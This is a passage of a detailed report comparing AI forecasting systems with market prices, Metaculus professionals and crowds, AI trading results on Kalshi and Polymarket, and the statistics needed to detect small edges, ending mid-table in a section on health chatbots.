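If all forecasters answer the same questions, the market's score is the same for each of them, so subtracting their scores from it can't change their order. If they answer different questions, the difficulty adjustment removes the market's score along with the effect of the questions.

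*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research (2026), compared rankings by Brier score with rankings by margin over the market price in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The two rankings were identical in every round. In the first round, in July 2024, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, and all 130 versions of the standard models did worse. The best was a version of GPT-4o, which scored 0.100. It had been given the price, as had 14 of the top 15. Ranking by margin over the market still put the versions that copied the price most closely first.

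The margin shows whether a forecaster scored better or worse than the market, which a Brier score alone does not. But for someone who already has the market price, one forecaster can be much more useful than another with the same margin. The less useful one may have copied the price with small errors, while the other may have reached similar accuracy from separate evidence.

### Information beyond the price

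To separate the two, Vaticinus Research tested whether outcomes are easier to predict from the price and the forecast together than from the price alone. The test uses logistic regression, first with only the price:

log odds of "yes" = a + b × (log odds of the price)

and then with a further term, c × (log odds of the forecast). The numbers a, b and c are whatever fits the outcomes best. If the forecaster copied the price, the new term repeats the old one and the fit doesn't improve. If the forecaster knows something that traders don't, it does.

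The improvement in average log score over the market price measures the information the forecasts add beyond the price. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat is the penalty for assigning a probability of about 37% to what happened. If the market prices every question at 50%, a forecaster who always says 71% or 29% and is on the right side 71% of the time adds 0.09 nats per question. A forecaster who always says 52% or 48% and is on the right side 52% of the time adds 0.001.

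Across the 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, standard models added an average of about 0.001 nats beyond the market price. This figure didn't rise from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations. In the one human round, 23 superforecasters who had each answered at least 20 market questions added an average of 0.09 nats.

Both figures include a correction, because adding any term to a regression, even random numbers, improves its fit to the data it was fitted to. With N questions, this spurious gain averages 1/(2N) nats, which is 0.002 for a model that answered 250 questions and 0.018 for a person who answered 28. Subtracting the gain lowered the models' average from 0.0046 to 0.0012 and the superforecasters' from 0.109 to 0.091.

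When the standard models received the market price in this test, their Brier scores improved a good deal, but the information they added beyond the price stayed close to zero, as it had been without the price. Copying the price did not displace useful information from their forecasts, because those forecasts had contained hardly any that the market price lacked.

The preprint describes the superforecasters' figure as about 75 times the models', a very unstable ratio because the models' figure is so close to zero. Comparing both groups on the same 56 questions is more informative. The superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003, a difference of 0.087 with a 95% range from 0.004 to 0.177, so the superforecasters' advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Some of it may come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as overpriced long shots,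 which anyone could do with a formula. Vaticinus Research tried to remove that part but had too few questions to get a clear answer.

The result for AI is narrower than the preprint's title suggests. The standard models with simple prompts that it covers are not the systems in the parity claim. Outside teams' systems, which search the web and combine models, appeared in only 13 of the rounds and added an average of 0.004 nats, or about zero without the best round. Judging by its name, Cassi's leading entry dates from May 10, 2026, so the data are unlikely to cover it. That entry beat the due-date market price by 0.022 in August, which suggests that it does add information, since a forecaster that only copied the market price could not have done so. However, nobody has published this test for it.

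The distinction matters to anyone who combines AI forecasts with market prices. It is also why Good Judgment pointed to a Financial Times test in which an AI system that relied on market trackers matched the market but did not beat it.

### Two market scores for one human round

The two analyses differ on how well the market did in July 2024. Dominus gives Brier scores of 0.083 for the superforecasters' median and 0.100 for the market on 57 questions, a lead of 0.017 for the superforecasters. Vaticinus Research gives 0.087 and 0.131 on 56 questions, a lead of 0.044.

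Most of the difference comes from the date of the price. Dominus uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, and Vaticinus Research uses the earlier price the institute recorded when it drew up the questions. The superforecasters worked during the days in between and could read the news that moved the market. They get credit for that news as well as for their judgment when they are compared with the older price. Adding one question can't lower the total error, so the small difference between the superforecasters' own two scores has to come from something else, probably from which people's forecasts went into the median.

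More than half of the superforecasters' apparent lead therefore disappears when the price is as recent as their forecasts. Their 0.09 nats beyond the price were also measured against the older price, and would probably be smaller against the newer one.

The market price was also unusually inaccurate on those questions. Over all 256 market questions that the standard models answered in that round, the older price scored 0.069, about half its error on the 56 with human forecasts. A few surprising outcomes can raise the error that much in such a small sample, and they give a good forecaster more room to beat the price than an ordinary set of questions would.

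## AI bots in Metaculus tournaments against professionals, the crowd and a one-prompt bot

ForecastBench has to compare this year's AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by having bots and people answer the same new questions at the same time. Its tournaments, which began in 2024 and are now called FutureEval, also include some very simple bots, which show how much the elaborate ones gain from their added complexity.

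### Ten professionals and ten bots

In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus released the questions one at a time, day and night, and closed each after 90 minutes, which is long enough for bots to answer but too short for a crowd of people to gather. Some questions also appeared on the main site, and bots can search the web, so a few bots may still have found a crowd forecast or a market price.

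Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, answered a random sample of 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so any advantage from fresher news would have gone to the bots. Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts private, so the bots could not copy them in the way that helps entrants on ForecastBench's market questions.

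Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into one, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. Choosing the ten best on the shared questions would have included bots that were merely lucky on them, inflating the team's score. Wilson and Bash reported the first results under this rule in early 2025, and had chosen the rule before they knew the outcome.

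### The score and six seasons of results

When the answer to a question is "yes", the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

The score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. When the answer is "no", the formula uses the probabilities of "no". A negative score means the professionals did better.

Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the professionals forecast 75%. If the event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(60/75) = −22.3. If it doesn't, their score is 100 × ln(40/25) = 47.0. If the true chance is 75%, the bots lose an average of 0.75 × 22.3 − 0.25 × 47.0 = 5.0 points. So a team that trails by 5 points per question is doing about as badly as one that forecasts 60% whenever it should forecast 75%.

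| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The professionals were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. The gap then nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026, when the bots improved by 18.8 points. The 95% range for that improvement is roughly 9 to 28 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The range around the score narrowed from 17 points to 7 on a similar number of questions, because the two teams now gave similar forecasts most of the time.

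### What a p-value of 0.935 means

For summer 2026, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally accurate teams would differ by at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equally accurate. A tournament with five questions would usually give a high p-value too, even if one team were much better.

The range in the last row of the table is more useful, and it can be calculated from the p-value. A p-value of 0.935 means that the gap of −0.26 points is 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 3.2 points and the 95% range extends about 6.3 points either side of the gap. The same standard error reproduces almost exactly the p-value of 0.784 that Wilson gives for the change since spring. The true gap could therefore be about 6 points in favor of either the professionals or the bots.

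The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because its range is wider. If a match requires the whole range to lie within 5 points of zero, the spring result narrowly qualifies and the summer result does not. Pooling the two seasons gives an average of about −0.8 and a range of roughly −4.4 to 2.8, which qualifies. But nobody chose the 5-point margin in advance, and a difference of 5 points is not trivial. Showing a match within 2 points would take more than 300 questions, even if the teams were exactly equal and their scores varied as little as they did in spring.

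The professionals look better if you count the questions they won instead of averaging scores. They scored higher on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. But the more confident side can win most questions and still be the worse forecaster. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 5% beats one of 10% by 5 points nine times out of ten and loses by 69 points the tenth time, so it scores about 2 points lower per question on average. In the spring tournament, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the professionals' wins.

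The bots' results also depended on the kind of question. In spring they trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones, but led by 3.5 on numeric ones. These samples are small, and numeric questions give bots one advantage, which is that they can submit a forecast with a spike at every whole number, while a person would have to draw the spikes by hand. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

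### The one-prompt bot

Developers of elaborate forecasting bots need to know whether their bots beat a simple bot that uses a good model. Metaculus provides this baseline by entering dozens of its own bots, which use different language models but nearly the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot searches the news, runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and supplies the question, the rules for settling it, a news summary and the date. Before giving a probability, the model must state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also steers the model toward persistence by telling it to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

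| Season | Model in the best one-prompt bot | Place among all bots |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| October–December 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| January–March 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| April–June 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

Until mid-2025, hardly any developer gained more from adding tools than Metaculus gained from choosing a strong model for its one-prompt bot. That changed in fall 2025. The bot's further drop from 14th to 18th does not indicate a continuing trend, because the field had grown and both places are in the top 10.4%.

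Even in spring 2026, only 17 bots finished above the one-prompt bot. All 17 were among the 111 entered by outside developers, so the one-prompt bot beat about 85% of the outside entries. That figure somewhat overstates its advantage. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so bots that miss questions fall behind, and the one-prompt bot was the best of 65 in-house bots, so its rank partly reflects luck. Still, missed questions and software errors are among the drawbacks of a complicated system. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites the developer of one of the best open-source bots, who lost 80 points by mixing up units once and about 150 by missing ten questions.

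Metaculus measures individual bots with the peer score, which *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* explains as a comparison with the geometric mean of the other entrants' forecasts. The difference between two bots' peer scores on a question is practically their head-to-head score. In fall 2025, the top five elaborate bots that ran GPT-5 beat the one-prompt bot with the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from better models, so this lead was equivalent to roughly six to twelve months of model improvement. This comparison is the best evidence that tools and agents help because it holds the model constant, but it covers only the five best bots, which were probably also lucky.

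The spring results are harder to interpret because the leading bots also had newer models. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a Metaculus survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. Developers could switch models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Some of the lead over the one-prompt bot may therefore come from the model and not from the tools. However, a newer model isn't always better, as the one-prompt bot scored slightly lower with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1.

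It is also unclear which tools help. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines multiple runs. None of the 33 features in the survey, from the choice of model to the method of research, had a statistically significant link to accuracy once Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Metaculus also ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups. The differences among the leading search services were small enough to be due to chance, and even the range for the bot with no search overlapped with the range for the standard news search.

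### Why the crowd forecast ranks so high

The main Metaculus site provides a free forecast called the Community Prediction, a median of all users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. It has ranked in the top ten on the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, although those users include beginners and people who glance at a question once. Their individual errors partly cancel out, as they did in the tournaments for US intelligence, and the peer score adds to the advantage because it penalizes outliers heavily.

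Suppose four people give an event probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 30%. The median is 75%. If the event happens, the geometric mean of the four probabilities is 62.4%, lowered by the 30% forecast, and the median scores 100 × ln(0.75/0.624) = 18.5. If the event doesn't happen, the geometric mean of the four probabilities for "no" is 25.5%, and the median, which gave "no" 25%, scores −1.8. So the median gains a lot when the outlier is wrong and loses little when the outlier is right. In practice the crowd forecast averages 14.8 points. Individual users may do better for a season, but few do so for two years.

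The top ten bots of spring 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points in their own tournament. Metaculus warns against concluding from these scores that the bots are level with the crowd, because a peer score depends on the opponents and the bots were facing other bots. The better comparison is Metaculus's running leaderboard, which scores one-prompt bots and the crowd on the site's open questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by May the best of these one-prompt bots were close to the crowd's accuracy but about 16 points behind the professionals. Elaborate bots score several points higher than one-prompt bots, so the best elaborate bots are probably level with the crowd or ahead of it.

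The crowd may also have become less useful for training bots. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the crowd's. The new prompt matched the crowd more closely than the old one, but it scored only 2.8 points per question in the live fall 2025 tournament, while the old one scored 4.7. One of several possible reasons is that a good bot has little left to learn from the crowd.

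### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that is open to both people and bots. Metaculus enters one-prompt bots in it, and their results can sound very good or rather poor depending on the comparison:

| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
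| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants, but that is a weak baseline because most entrants had answered too few questions to collect many points. Among the people who took the contest seriously, the bot ranked in the bottom half.

Elaborate bots have done much better. Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on August 20, including first. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

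These finishing places are weaker evidence than the comparison with professionals. Entrants can see the crowd forecast once Metaculus reveals it, and a bot that copied a forecast this good could rank high without any forecasting ability of its own. Copying alone would probably not win, since the winner has to beat everyone else who can see the same forecast. But luck can affect the rankings a lot over fifty questions, and with several strong bots competing, one of them is more likely to be lucky. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has a reason to play the results up, calls them "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

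Alexander also cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The two 2026 seasons against professionals support "equal", to within about 5 points a question, but not "beat", because the bot team has not yet finished a season ahead.

### Why a bigger team of bots does worse

Individual professionals are still more accurate than individual bots. In spring 2026, they took nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked everyone together on the shared questions. In summer, they took six of the top ten places, including the first four. This ranking also uses total score, which hurts bots that skip questions. One of Preseen's bots averaged 23.2 points in spring, enough for fifth place, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

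Averaging several bots' forecasts brings their score close to the professional team's. Against that team, the top spring bot scored −4.5 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or slightly better. The professionals probably gain less from averaging because they have already read one another's reasoning, so their remaining mistakes are more alike.

Accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then leveled off at about fifty. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the best ten, so adding the weaker bots lowered the score by more than the improvement since 2024. Many of the weaker bots run the same few models on the same news, so their mistakes probably don't cancel out much.

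The human crowd on Metaculus also includes everyone who forecasts, yet it ranks among the site's best forecasters. People may make more varied mistakes than bots. They can also skip questions they know nothing about, while most bots answer everything. For a free forecast from several bots, the spring figures suggest combining two to ten that have done well on earlier questions.

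## AI traders against prediction-market and bookmaker prices

A forecaster with information that the market price doesn't reflect can bet on the difference. Betting tests AI systems differently from the Metaculus tournaments because every profit comes from someone who took the other side. The results also depend on trading costs and the choice of stakes, which have little to do with forecasting. An AI trader therefore has two baselines to beat, the accuracy of the market price and the zero profit anyone can get by not betting.

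### What makes a price a fair baseline

An AI forecast and the market price it is compared with must reflect information up to the same date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 language models without web search with prices on Manifold, where people bet play money. On 208 questions, GPT-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.338, and the final price before each market closed had 0.098. But GPT-5.2's training data ended in September 2024, long before most of the questions resolved. Douven therefore also compared each model with the price on the date its training data ended. For GPT-5.2, that price scored 0.204, so matching the dates removed a little under half of the gap.

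Each model's error was still 1.6 to 2.6 times that of its matched price. The matching was imperfect because about a quarter of the markets had no bets by the cutoff dates of the four oldest models. For those, Douven used the opening price, usually 50%. Without these markets, the ratios were 1.4 to 2.7. All 15 models also did worse than a fixed 50% forecast, so a much weaker baseline than the market price would have been enough to show that their forecasts were poor.

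A market price is also a fair baseline only if the market has enough trading. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system that the hedge fund Bridgewater built. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.085 without seeing the price, and the price scored 0.096 (lower is better). On questions from busier markets, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, the system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111. The first sample is small, but a system that beats the price in a thinly traded market may well do worse than the price in a busier one.

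A bettor's profit also depends on trading costs. Buyers pay the asking price, sellers get the lower bid price, and the exchange may charge a fee. Suppose "yes" costs 52 cents to buy and sells for 48 cents. The midpoint of 50% is the right baseline for accuracy. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 51% is more accurate than the midpoint but can't expect to make money, because "yes" and "no" both cost 52 cents.

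### Prophet Arena: as accurate as the market, but losing money

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares language models with prices on Kalshi. It covered 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each with a 95% range of ±0.006. The two were about equally accurate, but the models had received the market price along with a set of news reports, so some of the agreement may come from copying the price.

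Yang and colleagues also placed an imaginary $1 bet on every contract. They bought "yes" if the model's probability was high relative to the price and "no" otherwise. GPT-5's bets returned 94 cents per dollar, with a range of 90 to 99 cents, and no model broke even. The same betting rule returned 90 cents per dollar when it used the market's probabilities.

A model can match the market and still lose money, partly because this rule requires it to bet every time. If an event has an even chance and "yes" and "no" each cost 53 cents, someone who knows nothing beyond the price gets back 50/53 on average, or about 94 cents per dollar. A cost of 3 cents per contract would be enough to produce GPT-5's loss.

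The other reason is that the Brier score depends on the absolute error in a probability, while the return on a bet depends on the ratio of the true chance to the price. Here is an invented example with no trading costs:

| | Price | Model's forecast | True chance | Model's Brier gain over the price | Expected return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 2% | 3% | 1% | −0.0003 | $0.50 |
| Even contest | 50% | 53% | 53% | +0.0009 | $1.06 |
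| Average | | | | +0.0003 | $0.78 |

The model has a better Brier score than the market but loses 22 cents per dollar bet. Its mistake on the long shot hardly affects its score but costs half the stake. Many of Prophet Arena's contracts must be long shots, because it has more than 50 per event, such as one for each team that could win a championship.

GPT-5 would have done better by not betting, although the paper's abstract calls the models' returns "promising". A sensible trader would place far fewer bets, so the 94 cents reflects the betting rule as well as the forecasts.

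### Real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models chose their own bets. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web and then buy, sell or do nothing. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%.

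On Polymarket, the same models lost an average of 1.1%. They traded there for four weeks, compared with eight on Kalshi, and could search the whole exchange for bets, while on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 fixed series of markets. Because of these differences, the smaller loss doesn't show that Polymarket is easier to beat.

Trading costs can add up to losses of this size. A trader who turns over the whole account ten times and loses 2% to costs each time ends up 18% down, even if every price is exactly right. Zhang and colleagues also valued open positions at the bid price. This is reasonable, since a trader could sell at that price, but a contract bought at 52 cents when the bid is 48 shows an immediate loss of 8%.

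Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object in *Foresight Arena* that profit mixes forecasting skill with timing and bet size, which is a good reason not to rank the six models by their losses. The models also traded in the same markets over the same eight weeks, so their results are far from six independent tests. But all six did much worse on Kalshi than keeping the $10,000, which is the free alternative for anyone thinking of giving a general-purpose model a trading account.

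Two figures from the study sound better than they are. One of xAI's Grok models won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket bets, but a trader who buys only 80-cent contracts should win 80% of them and just break even. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6%, but it did so with simulated money and over three days, which is too short to mean much.

### A bookmaker and 104 World Cup matches

Bookmakers' odds are also prices, once the bookmaker's margin is removed. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI assistants forecast every match about a day before kickoff and make a virtual bet of up to $100. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so a forecast that gives each outcome an equal chance scores 0.667.

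| | Brier score | Total bet | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.4688 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| $100 on every favorite | | $10,400 | +10.0% |

None of the assistants scored better than the bookmakers' odds, although 104 matches are too few to separate scores this close. Their probabilities were nearly the same as the bookmakers', with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. For the 32 knockout matches, the comparison used opening odds, probably set before the forecasts, which would have helped the assistants.

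Claude had the best Brier score of the four assistants but the worst return. It mentioned the odds in every forecast, but 58% of its bets went against the favorite, and those bets lost 24%. Betting $100 on the favorite every time, which requires no forecasting, made $1,041, more than any of the assistants made.

The 10% gain from backing favorites doesn't make it a good strategy. Favorites won more often than the odds implied in this tournament, but with a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, blind betting should lose about 5% in the long run. With only 104 bets, the 95% range around the gain runs from roughly −5% to 25%, and Grok's 10.3% could just as easily be luck.

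### Models do best when the price is near 50%

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi contracts at five moments between opening and closing. The models could search the web but were not shown the market price, and the paper compared each forecast with the price at the same moment. No model beat the price overall. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a skill of −7%, but its results depended heavily on how certain the market was.

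| Price at the time | Skill of Claude Opus 4.5 over the price | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | +30% | −12% to +30% |
| 10 to 20 points away | +7% | −41% to +8% |
| 20 to 40 points away | −19% | −86% to −19% |
| More than 40 points away | −69% | −168% to −69% |

Seven of the ten models had positive skill in the top row. Halawi's team found the same pattern in 2024, when its system did better than the crowd only on questions the crowd was uncertain about.

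The top row is less impressive than it looks because beating a price near 50% mostly means beating a score of 0.25, which is what forecasting 50% every time would get. Across the whole set, 73% of outcomes were "no". If that was also true of the contracts priced near 50%, forecasting 27% every time would have had a skill of 21% on them, and only Claude and GPT-5.2 did better than that.

The skill score exaggerates the models' failures when the true chance is near 0% or 100%. If the price and the true chance are both 5%, a model that forecasts 20% has a skill of −47%, compared with −9% for the same 15-point error when both are 50%.

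Claude's skill also varied with timing. It was +17% just after a contract opened and −83% just before it closed. Early prices may come from only a few traders, while late ones reflect news that has nearly settled the question. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and the 129 forecasts per model in the top row may include several for the same contract. Still, the pattern suggests trusting the price when it is close to 0 or 100% and consulting a model when it is near 50%.

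### Mixing a forecast with the price

Alur and colleagues also tested whether the AIA Forecaster adds information to the price. They used 322 contracts about politics, economics and technology, each at five dates, for 1,610 forecasts in total. The system scored 0.126, 14% worse than the market's 0.111. A weighted average of the system's forecast (0.33) and the price (0.67) scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market.

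For any weight w on the system's forecast,

mixture's score = w × (system's score) + (1 − w) × (price's score) − w(1 − w) × G

where G is the mean squared gap between the system's forecasts and the prices. With w = 0.33, the first two terms come to 0.116. The last term must therefore be about 0.0096, which means that the two typically differed by about 21 percentage points. With the best choice of weight, mixing helps whenever the system's score trails the price's by less than G. Here it trailed by 0.015, and G was about 0.044.

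The 95% range for the system's weight is 0.12 to 0.47, so the improvement is probably real. The range may be too narrow, because five forecasts of the same contract aren't independent tests.

This was also a backtest with web search. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. In a separate check on ForecastBench questions, removing the suspect forecasts made almost no difference. But the gain over the price was only 4%, so a few leaks about surprising outcomes could account for part of it. In a live test in August 2025, the system alone scored 0.100 on 64 contracts and the market scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of these comparisons include trading costs, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that anyone could have made money from the mixture.

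### The Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper found that the AI system did about as well as the market, and said it "at least does not perform worse". The fullest public account of the comparison comes from Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' work.

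The system's explanations suggest why. Its forecast for the April 2026 meeting relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the system listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which calculates probabilities from futures prices, among its starting points.

Superforecasters did better in an earlier Financial Times comparison. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that their forecasts of Federal Reserve rate decisions were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. The Fed normally makes eight of these decisions a year, so the comparison covers about 16, and a single surprise can change the result. In September 2025 the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score for that decision was better by less than 0.01.

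The market's advantage over other forecasters on these decisions comes from one meeting. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi made no errors and other forecasters made one, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders leaned toward a half-point cut and the other forecasters were divided.

### Reports of large profits

The strongest evidence that AI can beat market prices comes from companies with specialized systems. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the founder of Preseen had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said its share portfolio was beating the stock market by 25% and that it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Both claims come from the founders, not from audited accounts.

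Luck alone is a poor explanation for Preseen's profit. If bets are fair, accounts that start with $35 still average $35 however people bet, so at most one in 57,000 can reach $2 million. Trading costs make that even rarer, and there must be far fewer than 57,000 AI forecasting companies.

The profit also doesn't require extraordinary forecasts. Suppose a system finds contracts priced at 50 cents that have a 55% chance of paying out, and bets a tenth of its account on each. Every 100 bets, with 55 wins and 45 losses, multiply the account by

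1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵ = 1.65

Ignoring costs, turning $35 into $2 million would take about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months. But by the end, each bet would be about $200,000, far more than most contracts can absorb without the price moving. When asked whether he could do it again, the founder said that the easy money on Kalshi was limited, that his system had already taken it, and that people with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

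A 25% margin is much easier to get by luck. If 100 traders with no skill each made 100 even-money bets of equal size, the luckiest would typically finish about 25% ahead. If only that trader publicized the result, the public would hear of one success and no failures. FutureSearch may well have real skill, but we can't judge its margin without knowing how many bets it made and how many other companies tried.

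This selection also makes the reports a poor guide to what the next AI trader will earn. Before fees, every dollar won on an exchange is lost by someone else, so traders as a group can't come out ahead. *Prediction Arena* is more informative about ordinary models because it published the results of all six that traded with real money. Those results don't contradict Preseen's claim, since Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialized ones. But as specialized systems correct wrong prices, the market becomes a harder baseline for later systems.

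Preseen has a public record in tournaments. Its bot placed third in the spring Metaculus Cup and, according to Astral Codex Ten, beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions. These results make the profit more believable, but they measure accuracy against other entrants, not earnings against prices. Cassi's system comes closest to having a public record against prices, since it beat the current market price on ForecastBench by 0.022. Foresight Arena will record forecasts publicly before the outcomes are known, but so far Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have published only simulated results.

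### How many questions a small edge needs

Suppose that prices near 50% are wrong by 5 points and a forecaster is always exactly right. On a typical question, the price is 50% and the true chance is 55%. If the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is better than the market's by 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475. If it doesn't, the forecaster's score is worse by 0.3025 − 0.25 = 0.0525. The average gain is

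0.55 × 0.0475 − 0.45 × 0.0525 = 0.0025

This is the square of the 5-point error. The results of single questions vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.05, twenty times the gain itself. The usual test, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, has an 80% chance of detecting the gain if the number of questions is at least

(2.8 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² = 56² ≈ 3,100

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the same variance but test only for a gain, which lowers the number to about 2,500.

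| Error in the price | Brier gain per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 19,600 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,100 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 750 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 320 |

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent and the forecaster is perfect. If the forecaster's probabilities are off by 3 points and its errors are unrelated to the market's, the gain falls to 0.0016 and the number of questions needed rises to about 10,000. The World Cup test had 104 matches, TimeSeek had 150 contracts and the AIA Forecaster's live test had 64, so none could have detected an edge of this size. Even Prophet Arena, with 1,367 events, could reliably detect only price errors of about 8 points or more.

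Bets of equal size can reveal a 5-point error sooner, with about 780 questions if there are no trading costs, or about 2,200 if "yes" costs 52 cents instead of 50. They test whether the forecaster is on the right side of the price, which is easier to show than that its probability is closer to the truth. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI traders bet on hundreds of markets every week, so a few months of trading would be enough. Preseen and FutureSearch could probably settle the question by publishing all their bets, including the losing ones.

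## AI advice to patients and investors against what they would do without it

A chatbot that advises a patient or an investor leaves the decision to that person, whereas an AI trader acts on its own forecasts. The person may misread or ignore the advice, so accurate advice does not guarantee a good outcome. The baseline is how the person would have fared without the chatbot, whether they used their usual sources, followed a simple default such as seeing a doctor whenever in doubt, or had no advice at all.

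Nobody can observe the same person both with and without advice, so researchers give a chatbot to a randomly chosen group and compare their results with those of people who didn't get it. The comparison reflects any problems in how people use the advice, such as misunderstanding or ignoring it. It can also show a benefit from mediocre advice if people would otherwise have guessed, but it shows none from advice to do what they would have done anyway.

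### Chatbots against search engines

In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots help with that decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Then 1,298 adults in the UK read the scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

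The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
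| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
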